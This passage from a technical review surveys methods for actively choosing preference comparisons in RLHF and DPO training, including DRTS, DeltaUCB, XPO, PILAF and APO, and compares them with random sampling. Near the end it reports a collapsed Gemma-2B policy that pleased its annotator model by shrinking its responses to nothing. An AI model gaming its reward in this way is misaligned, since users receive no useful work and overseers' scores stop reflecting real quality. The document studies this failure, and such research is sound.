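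The system scored the pairs with an ensemble of 100 small networks. For a prompt that asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative, the highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

After each batch of labels, the policy learned from the two responses in each query and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It also trained on another 64 unlabeled prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

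Online training of this kind tends to collapse after a while. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every reinforcement signal. The signal for a response is then

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in its pair. Without the constant ε, they had to stop early or lower the learning rate, and both gave worse results.

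With fewer than 20,000 labels, the complete system matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The simulator judged both systems' responses against those of the original Gemma model on 1,000 new prompts.

The rule that Asghari and colleagues call "information-directed exploration" is infomax. It does not estimate regret or divide it by information gain, and it does not single out information about the best response. The regret bounds for information-directed sampling therefore do not apply to this system, and the system's success is not evidence for the information ratio.

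The tenfold saving also combines the effects of online training and active selection. Comparing infomax with the paper's online system that uses random pairs is a fairer test of selection. That system has a simpler reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger one did not help it. Infomax had a higher win rate in their plots, but they do not convert the difference into a number of labels, so the reported figures do not show how much of the tenfold saving is due to selection.

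The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each system, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended the curves to a million labels for the active system and a billion for the offline one. The offline curve therefore reaches 5,000 times beyond the largest amount of data in the experiment.

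Small errors in the exponent b greatly change the extrapolated saving. The saving grows from about 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the active system as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving would reach only about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but every curve in the experiment with Gemini Nano appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward model.

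### Why infomax may suit an improving policy

Infomax performed worse in one of these experiments, but the best system in the other used it. Asghari and colleagues do not report a run with double Thompson sampling, so infomax may simply have been good enough. If infomax does work better when the policy keeps learning, the following reasons are plausible but conjectural.

As the policy improves, it generates fewer bad responses, so there are fewer for infomax to waste labels on. With a fixed model and 100 candidates per prompt, many candidates stay poor throughout, whereas with 16 candidates from the current policy, even the weaker ones are responses the policy might still give, so learning to avoid them is useful.

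The reward model is also used differently. In the experiment with Gemini Nano, it was only used to pick the best response. In the online system, it is used to train the policy, partly on the lowest-scoring response to each prompt, so mistakes about poor responses can make the policy worse. Knowledge of the whole reward function may also stay useful for longer than knowledge of which response is best. The best of 16 current responses may be mediocre after a thousand more updates, while a better understanding of what annotators value carries over to new responses.

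Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that double Thompson sampling was designed to keep cumulative regret low, which matters when a chatbot asks its own users to compare answers, but that Dwaracherla and colleagues judged it by a standard suited to paid annotation.

For paid annotation, Liu and colleagues use Thompson sampling to choose one response that could be the best. To make the label informative, they pair it with the response that makes the outcome most uncertain across the plausible reward functions. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, updating each policy throughout. Their system needed fewer labels than both online training without active selection and two other active methods. They also found that choosing both responses purely for uncertainty was not the best rule for paid annotation, even when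 the policy kept improving.

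## Choosing comparisons for the policy trained on them

A label improves a reward model only if the model could not already predict it, but a policy can learn even from a label that the reward model predicted with near certainty, because the policy may still be writing the worse kind of response. This helps explain why training on the same pairs could produce a good reward model but a poor policy in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments.

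### What one comparison does to a policy

The implicit reward that a DPO policy gives a response is

r_π(x, y) = τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

which is positive when the policy is likelier to write the response than the reference policy is. Let q be the first response's chance of winning according to these implicit rewards, and let p be its true chance. On average over the annotator's possible answers, a training step on the pair moves the policy's weights in proportion to

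(p − q) · (∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)).

Before training, the policy and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and q is 0.5 for every pair. If the probabilities in the four-comparison example are correct, p − q is 0 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.48 for D. A rule that picks the largest predicted gap in quality therefore picks D, which the Fisher score ranks last.

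The two rules select different comparisons because one chooses data for the reward model and the other for the policy. D's label would give the reward model almost no new information, but the policy has not yet learned to prefer the better response, and training on D moves it toward that response more consistently than training on the other comparisons. On A, the labels move the policy in opposite directions equally often, so their effects cancel out. D's advantage is temporary because training on it has no further effect on average once q reaches 0.98.

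### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality within a pair can matter more than the quality of either response. They hypothesize that a model can learn from some natural pairs even when the preferred response is no better than what it can already write. Training the model to imitate that response would not help, but training it to prefer that response to the other would make its own responses better than both.

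Their simplest experiment defines quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1, almost the same as before training. The policy had learned which direction to change the number of headings, but the data didn't indicate how far.

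The same approach worked on ordinary benchmarks. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. For about 271,000 prompts, they paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters and treated the larger model's response as the winner without consulting a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9, so judging the pairs individually did not raise the average.

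Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. Each model is a weight vector, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between that vector and the true weights. This cosine is α₀ for the student, α₁ for the better teacher and α₂ for the worse one. Training pushes the student along the difference between the teachers' normalised weights. The component of this push along the true weights is α₁ − α₂, which is positive no matter how poor both teachers are.

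Suppose the cosines are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, so the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. The push can still help, because the student improves if

(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors).

The left side is 0.072, while the right side is typically only about 0.02 in size if the errors point in random directions among 1,000 features. Training for too long still harms the student, which eventually learns the teachers' errors. The theorem also requires the errors to be nearly unrelated, which may not hold for language models trained on much of the same text.

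A larger quality gap between the two responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o to score response quality from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than before training. During this training, the policy became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than the policy's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

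### Looking for gaps in a pool of responses

Pairing a large model with a small one ignores what the learner knows about a particular prompt. Melikidze and colleagues use an uncertain reward model to look for large gaps instead. Their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, works through about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt in the batch.
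2. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model gives each response j a mean reward rⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ.
3. A selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A large Qwen 3 model scores both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

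They propose two rules for step 3. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a reward for each response uniformly between rⱼ − c·sⱼ and rⱼ + c·sⱼ, where c sets the width of the interval, and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again for each response and picks the one with the lowest draw. Ordinary double Thompson sampling picks the response with the highest draw both times.

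DeltaUCB makes no random draws. It picks the pair (j, k) with the largest

σ( (rⱼ + c·sⱼ) − (rₖ − c·sₖ) ),

which is the most optimistic estimate of one response's chance of beating another. Since σ is increasing, this means pairing the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound, unless a single response has both. Both rules sometimes choose an uncertain response whose average prediction is less extreme. Applied to the reward differences in the running example, DeltaUCB would make the same choices as OFUL: D with c = 1 and B with c = 2.

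### Results with DPO

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of labelled pairs to train two models, both starting from Tülu 3 8B. One was a policy, trained with DPO and tested on mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and chat (AlpacaEval 2). The other was a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the judge's average scores for the responses in each dataset.

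| Selection rule | Mean policy gain | RewardBench 2 gain | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
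| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |

DeltaQwen always pairs the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and needs no labels. The rule in the last row needs the judge to score all 30 responses.

The four rules with gaps above 1.5 points produced much better policies than the other three. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good. Infomax favoured small, erratic models, so even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre. The widest gap, in the last row, did not give the best policy, which fits the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found. But random pairs had an average gap of 0.96, well above their threshold of 0.55, and still did poorly. The two experiments used different judges and different pools of models, so the threshold may not carry over.

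Melikidze and colleagues' infomax result is weak evidence against the variance rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, because the two rules measure uncertainty differently. Melikidze and colleagues combine separate reward intervals for the two responses, so their rule counts errors shared by both reward estimates, which the variance rule leaves out. Their double Thompson sampling also treats rewards separately, drawing each one independently, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues drew a whole reward function.

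Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the policy score and 0.02 in the RewardBench 2 score as significant. By this standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, DRTS averaged 0.114 for policies and 0.277 for reward models, and DeltaUCB averaged 0.101 and 0.282. The advantage for policies remains large, but for reward models the two rules no longer beat random selection and are about level with its single result of 0.278. The main results may slightly overstate the benefit of active selection because each active rule used the best of 12 combinations of settings, chosen by benchmark score, while random selection had no such settings to tune.

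AlpacaEval 2 also strongly affects the average. Without it, the mean policy gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random selection, and it overtakes DeltaQwen.

Active selection greatly reduces the number of labels needed to train a policy. DPO produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. On three other sets of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, DRTS improved the policy by 0.088 to 0.107, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random selection. However, a large predicted gap does not guarantee better results, and a gap-based filter did not help in experiments by Oh and colleagues.

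### How much depends on DPO

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the policy training with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. IPO trains the policy to win as often as possible against a fixed policy. SimPO drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table shows the mean policy gain with each method.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
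| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

DRTS outscored random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO difference could be chance, since scores in repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015. Starting from DPO with random pairs, switching to SimPO also improved the policy more than switching to DRTS did. Much of the benefit of selection therefore seems to come from compensating for a weakness of DPO, at least in this setup. Selection still saved labels with IPO and SimPO, because DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer comparisons than random selection needed.

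### What the gap costs

Generating 30 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 GPU hours, judging them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. Melikidze and colleagues judged every response in advance so that they could compare many selection rules. Their whole research project, including failed experiments, used about 200,000 GPU hours. A project using one rule would still have to generate all 30 responses per prompt, but it would judge only two of them, which would reduce the judging to about 40 GPU hours. Generating responses for only 10,000 prompts would take about 100 GPU hours.

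A smaller pool can work if it contains both good and bad responses. In a separate set of runs, DRTS improved the policy by 0.112 with all 30 models and by 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, less than random selection achieved with the full pool.

Gap-based rules also use the labelling budget on comparisons whose answers are easiest to guess. DeltaQwen produced the best DPO policy without any labels, and GPT-4o's verdicts did not improve Geng and colleagues' pairs. Melikidze and colleagues do not report a run in which DRTS chooses the pairs and the reward model's prediction replaces the judge's verdict, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from better pairs. The labels do keep the reward model up to date, which may matter most in specialised fields where no good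 reward model exists initially.

### Rewarding the policy for exploring

A policy that generates its own candidates may never write the response it most needs to learn about. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO fail, since it compares two responses from the current policy in each round. In their example, there are two possible responses and the reference policy almost never writes the better one, so online DPO can collect many labels without any involving that response. For up to ½·e^(1/(8τ)) rounds, there is a constant chance that every policy online DPO produces falls short of the best by at least 1/8. With τ = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

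Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy and adds one term to the DPO objective. The new policy maximises

∑ log σ( r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻) ) − α ∑ log π(ỹ | x),

where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ the other. The first sum is ordinary DPO. The second encourages the policy to move probability away from what the reference policy tends to write, and α controls how strongly.

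This is a form of the optimism used in OFUL. For the best possible policy, the implicit reward of a response equals its true reward minus V(x), the highest value achievable on that prompt after the penalty for drifting from the reference. Rearranging gives

V(x) = r(x, y) − τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

A policy that assigns less probability to ỹ therefore implies a higher V(x). Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the extra term favours the one that implies the most undiscovered reward. The method requires no ensemble and, unlike OFUL, no confidence intervals.

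Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds the best of the policies produced falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C log|Π| / T),

ignoring constants and further logarithms. R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max bounds the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C measures how well a single distribution over responses could cover everything those policies might write. The reference policy does not have to provide that coverage, so the guarantee holds even when it rarely writes good responses.

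The experiment was small, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds. XPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for DPO without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains may be noise.

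Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrived independently at almost the same method, SELM. They start from a reward model r that should both fit the labels and allow for a very good response:

maximise over r: α · max_y r(x, y) − (loss of r on the labels).

Two reward models may fit the labels equally well but differ about responses that nobody has compared. The optimistic term favours the one that predicts a higher maximum, and feedback on the response at that maximum then shows whether the prediction was right. After adding a penalty for drift and expressing the reward through the policy, Zhang and colleagues obtain

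maximise over π: −(DPO loss) − ατ · E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_ref.

In each of three rounds, the policy generates one new response to each prompt. A small ranking model ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. SELM raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 16.2 points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.8 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains are relative to the models before training, so they include the effects of DPO itself and of pairing the best response with the worst. SELM also outperformed iterative DPO in direct comparisons, with almost no extra computation.

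### When one response always wins

The factor e^(2R_max) in XPO's guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards. With a range of 4, it is about 3,000. Because the error falls only with the square root of T, the number of labels needed grows by the square of this factor, which is nearly nine million. Xie and colleagues describe this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that a different method avoids it.

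They trace the problem to the opponent. Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0 and two better responses have rewards of 4 and 6. Against the reference response, they win 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so it takes many labels to tell which is better. Against each other, the better one wins 88% of the time. In general, for two responses whose rewards differ by Δ,

error in reward ≈ (error in preference probability) / σ′(Δ),

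where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. At Δ = 0, an error of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the reward. At Δ = 4 it corresponds to 0.57.

Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. It replaces the bonus for high rewards with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against a second policy, the sampler π_sam:

∑ log σ( r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻) ) + α · E[ σ( r_π(x, y) − r_π(x, y′) ) ],

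with y drawn from π and y′ from π_sam. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains almost nothing by imagining even larger rewards for a response that already wins nearly every time.

The second change is to replace the sampler in stages. It starts as the reference policy and stays fixed while the method trains a new policy against it. The new policy then becomes the sampler for the next stage. A weak sampler cannot identify the best response, but it can identify one that is better than its own by a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the sampler is good enough for comparisons with it to distinguish strong responses. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order

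d · R_max⁷ · log|ℛ| / ε²,

ignoring other logarithms, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. With a range of 4, R_max⁷ is about 16,000. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d features, although an extension covers more general models.

The full bonus requires sampling new responses from π at every update, which was too slow in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore used a simpler bonus, α · E[σ(−r_π(x, y′))], and proved that nearly the same guarantee holds when τ is small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the annotator.

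| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | MT-Bench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO came first on all three quality measures, but on held-out prompts it beat DPO by only one percentage point. The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO lower the probability of existing responses, which tends to make the policy generate longer ones.

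Chen and colleagues also varied which policy supplied the second response in ordinary iterative DPO. When both responses came from the current policy, its win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one came from the reference policy, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. The current policy already beat the reference policy so easily that further comparisons between them improved it less.

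This seems to contradict delta learning, which favours weak opponents, but the two may apply at different stages of training. In Melikidze and colleagues' pool, many of the preferred responses came from models much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, so the policy could improve a lot just by learning what separates good responses from bad. A policy that generates its own candidates has no outside source of good responses. Once it reliably beats its earlier self, it has to learn from differences among its own better responses. This explanation is a conjecture, because no experiment here varies both the gap and the policy's stage of training together.

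### Deriving the pairs from the policy's objective

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a way of generating pairs from the goal of RLHF itself, which is to maximise true reward minus the penalty for drift. DPO instead fits the labels, and the two goals can push the policy in different directions. Write Δ* for the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ_π for the difference in their implicit rewards. When both responses come from the current policy, the two gradients weight each pair differently:

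- the gradient of the true objective weights it by Δ* − Δ_π
- the DPO gradient weights it by σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ_π), which is approximately σ′(Δ_π) · (Δ* − Δ_π).

DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs with a large implicit gap, where σ′ is small. Generating each pair more often, by a factor of 1/σ′(Δ_π), would correct this. That factor equals

2 + e^(Δ_π) + e^(−Δ_π),

and each part of the sum corresponds to a way of generating responses. The 2 corresponds to drawing both from the current policy π. The exponentials correspond to drawing one from each of two altered policies,

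π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(r_π(x, y)) and π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(−r_π(x, y)).

The policy π⁺ exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and π⁻ partly reverses them. If Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the constants that make these probabilities sum to one, the method uses the altered policies with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) and draws both responses from π otherwise. With this choice, and with suitable weights on the prompts, Feng and colleagues prove that

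gradient of the DPO loss = −(constant) · (gradient of the true objective) + second-order error.

The correction favors pairs that Fisher weighting gives less weight. If the policy's implicit rewards matched the predictions in the running example, a pair like D would receive 14 times as much extra sampling as a pair like A, but it has one-fourteenth of the Fisher weight. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the method begins with ordinary sampling and departs from it only as the policy moves away from its reference. The approximation is good when the implicit rewards are close to the true ones. The proof applies to the exact scheme, not to the simplified version used in the experiments.

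Feng and colleagues tested that version on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, using a reward model in place of annotators. The method reached higher rewards than the other sampling methods and drifted less from the reference policy, whether they collected new labels after each pass through the data or after every training step. In the first setting, it reduced annotation and computation by more than 40%.

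## Active selection against random sampling

Random sampling takes almost no computation, so an active rule is useful only if it performs better with the same number of labels. In theory, its advantage can be very large or zero, depending on which comparisons are in the pool.

### A problem that defeats random sampling

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a problem on which random sampling almost always fails. There are N prompts with two responses each, and the learner can collect only T labels, far fewer than N. All prompts but one have the difference vector (1, 0), and the remaining prompt has (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

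A learner that picks prompts at random will probably never pick the odd one. If all its labels favour the first response, the best-fitting weights of length α or less are (α, 0). With these weights, the policy picks the right response on every ordinary prompt. On the odd prompt, the predicted difference is −α/2, so the policy picks the worse response and loses α/2. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. Random sampling then fails with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the probability of failure is at least 90%, and the loss from failure is 9.2.

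The paper's active method, APO, uses the width rule with the Fisher matrix in place of V, and it chooses the prompt as well as the responses. In this problem, it would select the odd prompt for its first or second label. One correct label of each kind is enough to recover θ exactly, because the best fit then points midway between the two difference vectors, as the true weights do.

Das and colleagues prove that in the general case, APO's loss on the worst prompt is at most about d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the length of θ. Here κ is again the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The published version (Das et al., 2025) adds a lower bound of order d/√T for action sets shaped like a d-dimensional hypercube, so APO is within a factor of about √κ of the best possible rate.

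That factor can be huge. In the problem with the odd prompt, κ is about N², or 100 million for 10,000 prompts, and the upper bound stays above 9.2 until the learner has millions of labels. APO solves the problem quickly, but its speed does not follow from the general theorem.

The result also depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. With random sampling, the policy gets 9,999 of the 10,000 prompts right, so its average loss is below 0.001. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun criticise the worst-case measure because it depends only on the worst context. The measure is sensible if the rare prompt asks about a drug overdose, and less so if it asks for a poem in an unusual form.

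In the first of two experiments by Das and colleagues, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on the 5% of comparisons that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In 60% of contests, a policy trained with the 10% of the data that APO selected beat one trained with a random 40%.

The second experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. With 2,000 labels each, APO's policy again won 60% of contests against random sampling's. But Das and colleagues had built the training set to make selection matter. They sorted the comparisons by reward difference, as scored by a larger reward model, and took 4,500 from the closest group, 2,500 from the middle and 1,000 from the most one-sided. Close comparisons made up 56% of the training set, compared with about 43% of the source data, so the 60% win rate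 applies to a pool with more near-ties than usual.

### When random sampling is already optimal

Suppose that all labels are equally noisy and that the difference vectors z have length 1 and are spread evenly across all d dimensions. The average of zzᵀ over the pool, M, is then the identity divided by d. This makes zᵀM⁻¹z equal to d for every comparison, which is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition for an optimal design. Sampling uniformly from this pool is therefore both D-optimal and G-optimal, so no selection rule can improve on it by either criterion.

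A particular random sample will be slightly uneven, but once the labels far outnumber the d features, random sampling needs only about (d − 1)/2 extra labels to match the optimal determinant. With ten features, that is about five extra labels, whether the total is 1,000 or 100,000.

Most pools lie somewhere between these two extremes. To guarantee the same worst-case variance as the optimal design, random sampling needs

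(largest zᵀM⁻¹z in the pool) / d

times as many labels. This ratio is 1 for the even pool, 1.9 for the four-comparison example and 5,000 for Das and colleagues' problem with 10,000 prompts. Computing it takes the features of the candidates but no labels, so a project could do it before paying any annotators. A ratio near 1 would not rule out other gains, for instance from avoiding one-sided comparisons.

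### Robots and video games

The first experiments on this question used robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies from comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. Their system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and selected the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, which is essentially infomax.

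Christiano and colleagues tested the disagreement rule by replacing it with random selection. They averaged five runs with 700 simulated labels on each robotics task, and three runs with 5,500 on each Atari game. In some tasks the rule made performance worse. They call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer.

The timing of the labels also mattered. In runs that collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

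*PEBBLE* (2021) reports similarly mixed results. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random selection on a simulated four-legged robot, but did no better than random on two simpler robots. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that disagreement sampling helped a robot arm learn some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared more rules on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers who can make mistakes, skip questions or declare a tie. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Rules that spread queries evenly over the space of behaviours were no better than random selection and took longer.

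The two uncertainty rules also led to more ties than the others, yet they produced better policies. This may depend on the teacher being allowed to declare a tie. An answer of "about equal" shows that the reward difference is small, but if the teacher has to pick one of two equal clips, the choice is random. A tie option on the annotation form could therefore make close comparisons more useful.

The advantage of active selection can also depend on how many labels are collected before it starts. In one task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a learner with 50 initial labels scored 41.6 with disagreement sampling and 34.2 with random selection. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial labels. The paper attributes this to 25 labels being too few to train a useful ensemble, and 100 being enough to train a good reward model without selection.

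*LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives at once, gained only modestly from choosing the most uncertain pairs in a tenfold pool. How much behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips the learner chose.

### Selecting confident predictions for DPO

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) select data for DPO using two scores. The first is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, estimated from eight samples. The second is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. The combined rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest reward difference.

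Choosing the pairs with the largest difference is the opposite of entropy sampling on labels. It aims to find confident mistakes, which produce the largest DPO gradients, so it helps only if enough of the policy's confident predictions are wrong. Muldrew and colleagues checked the selected pairs and found many such errors.

The experiments trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. Each batch had 128 labels, and the models restarted from their original weights after every batch. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the initial model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

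| Task and labels | Random (%) | Prompt entropy (%) | Reward difference (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The reward difference accounts for most of the gain. Prompt entropy added little, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend leaving it out. On reviews, the reward-difference rule reached 87% with 512 labels, almost matching random selection with 768, a saving of about a third. The rules performed equally well when measured after the first batch, as expected, because implicit rewards all start at zero.

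This rule also suits GPT-4 as an annotator, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when queried twice. With noisier annotators, more of the apparent mistakes would be labeling errors, and training on them would update the policy in the wrong direction.

### The same rule with newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the combined rule with random sampling in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback. The annotators were three versions of GPT-5 and three reward models: an old, weak one called DeBERTa, a strong one from Skywork and a safety model called Beaver. Both methods had the same number of labels and training steps, and each result is an average over three runs.

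Oh and colleagues measured how often the annotator model preferred the policy's responses after DPO to its responses before. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect damage that the annotator model might miss. The table shows some of the most contrasting results.

| Task, policy and annotator | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, active (points) |
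|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and annotator, including all six with a GPT-5 model. On UltraFeedback with the full GPT-5, the actively trained policy did no better than the policy it started from.

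The active rule's clearest advantage was that Gemma-2B collapsed less often on the harmlessness task. A collapsed policy has learned to satisfy the annotator model without being useful. In one example, Gemma-2B's win rate according to Beaver rose above 70% while its responses shrank from 206 characters to nothing within 500 steps, which made them harmless but not useful.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce this risk when training is fragile. Across 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. But in one combination only the active policy collapsed. The spread of the results also suggests that most of these averages reflect a single collapsed run out of three, so a few more runs could change the pattern.

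Each cycle of selecting data and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the extra time is spent generating and scoring candidates that the rule then discards.

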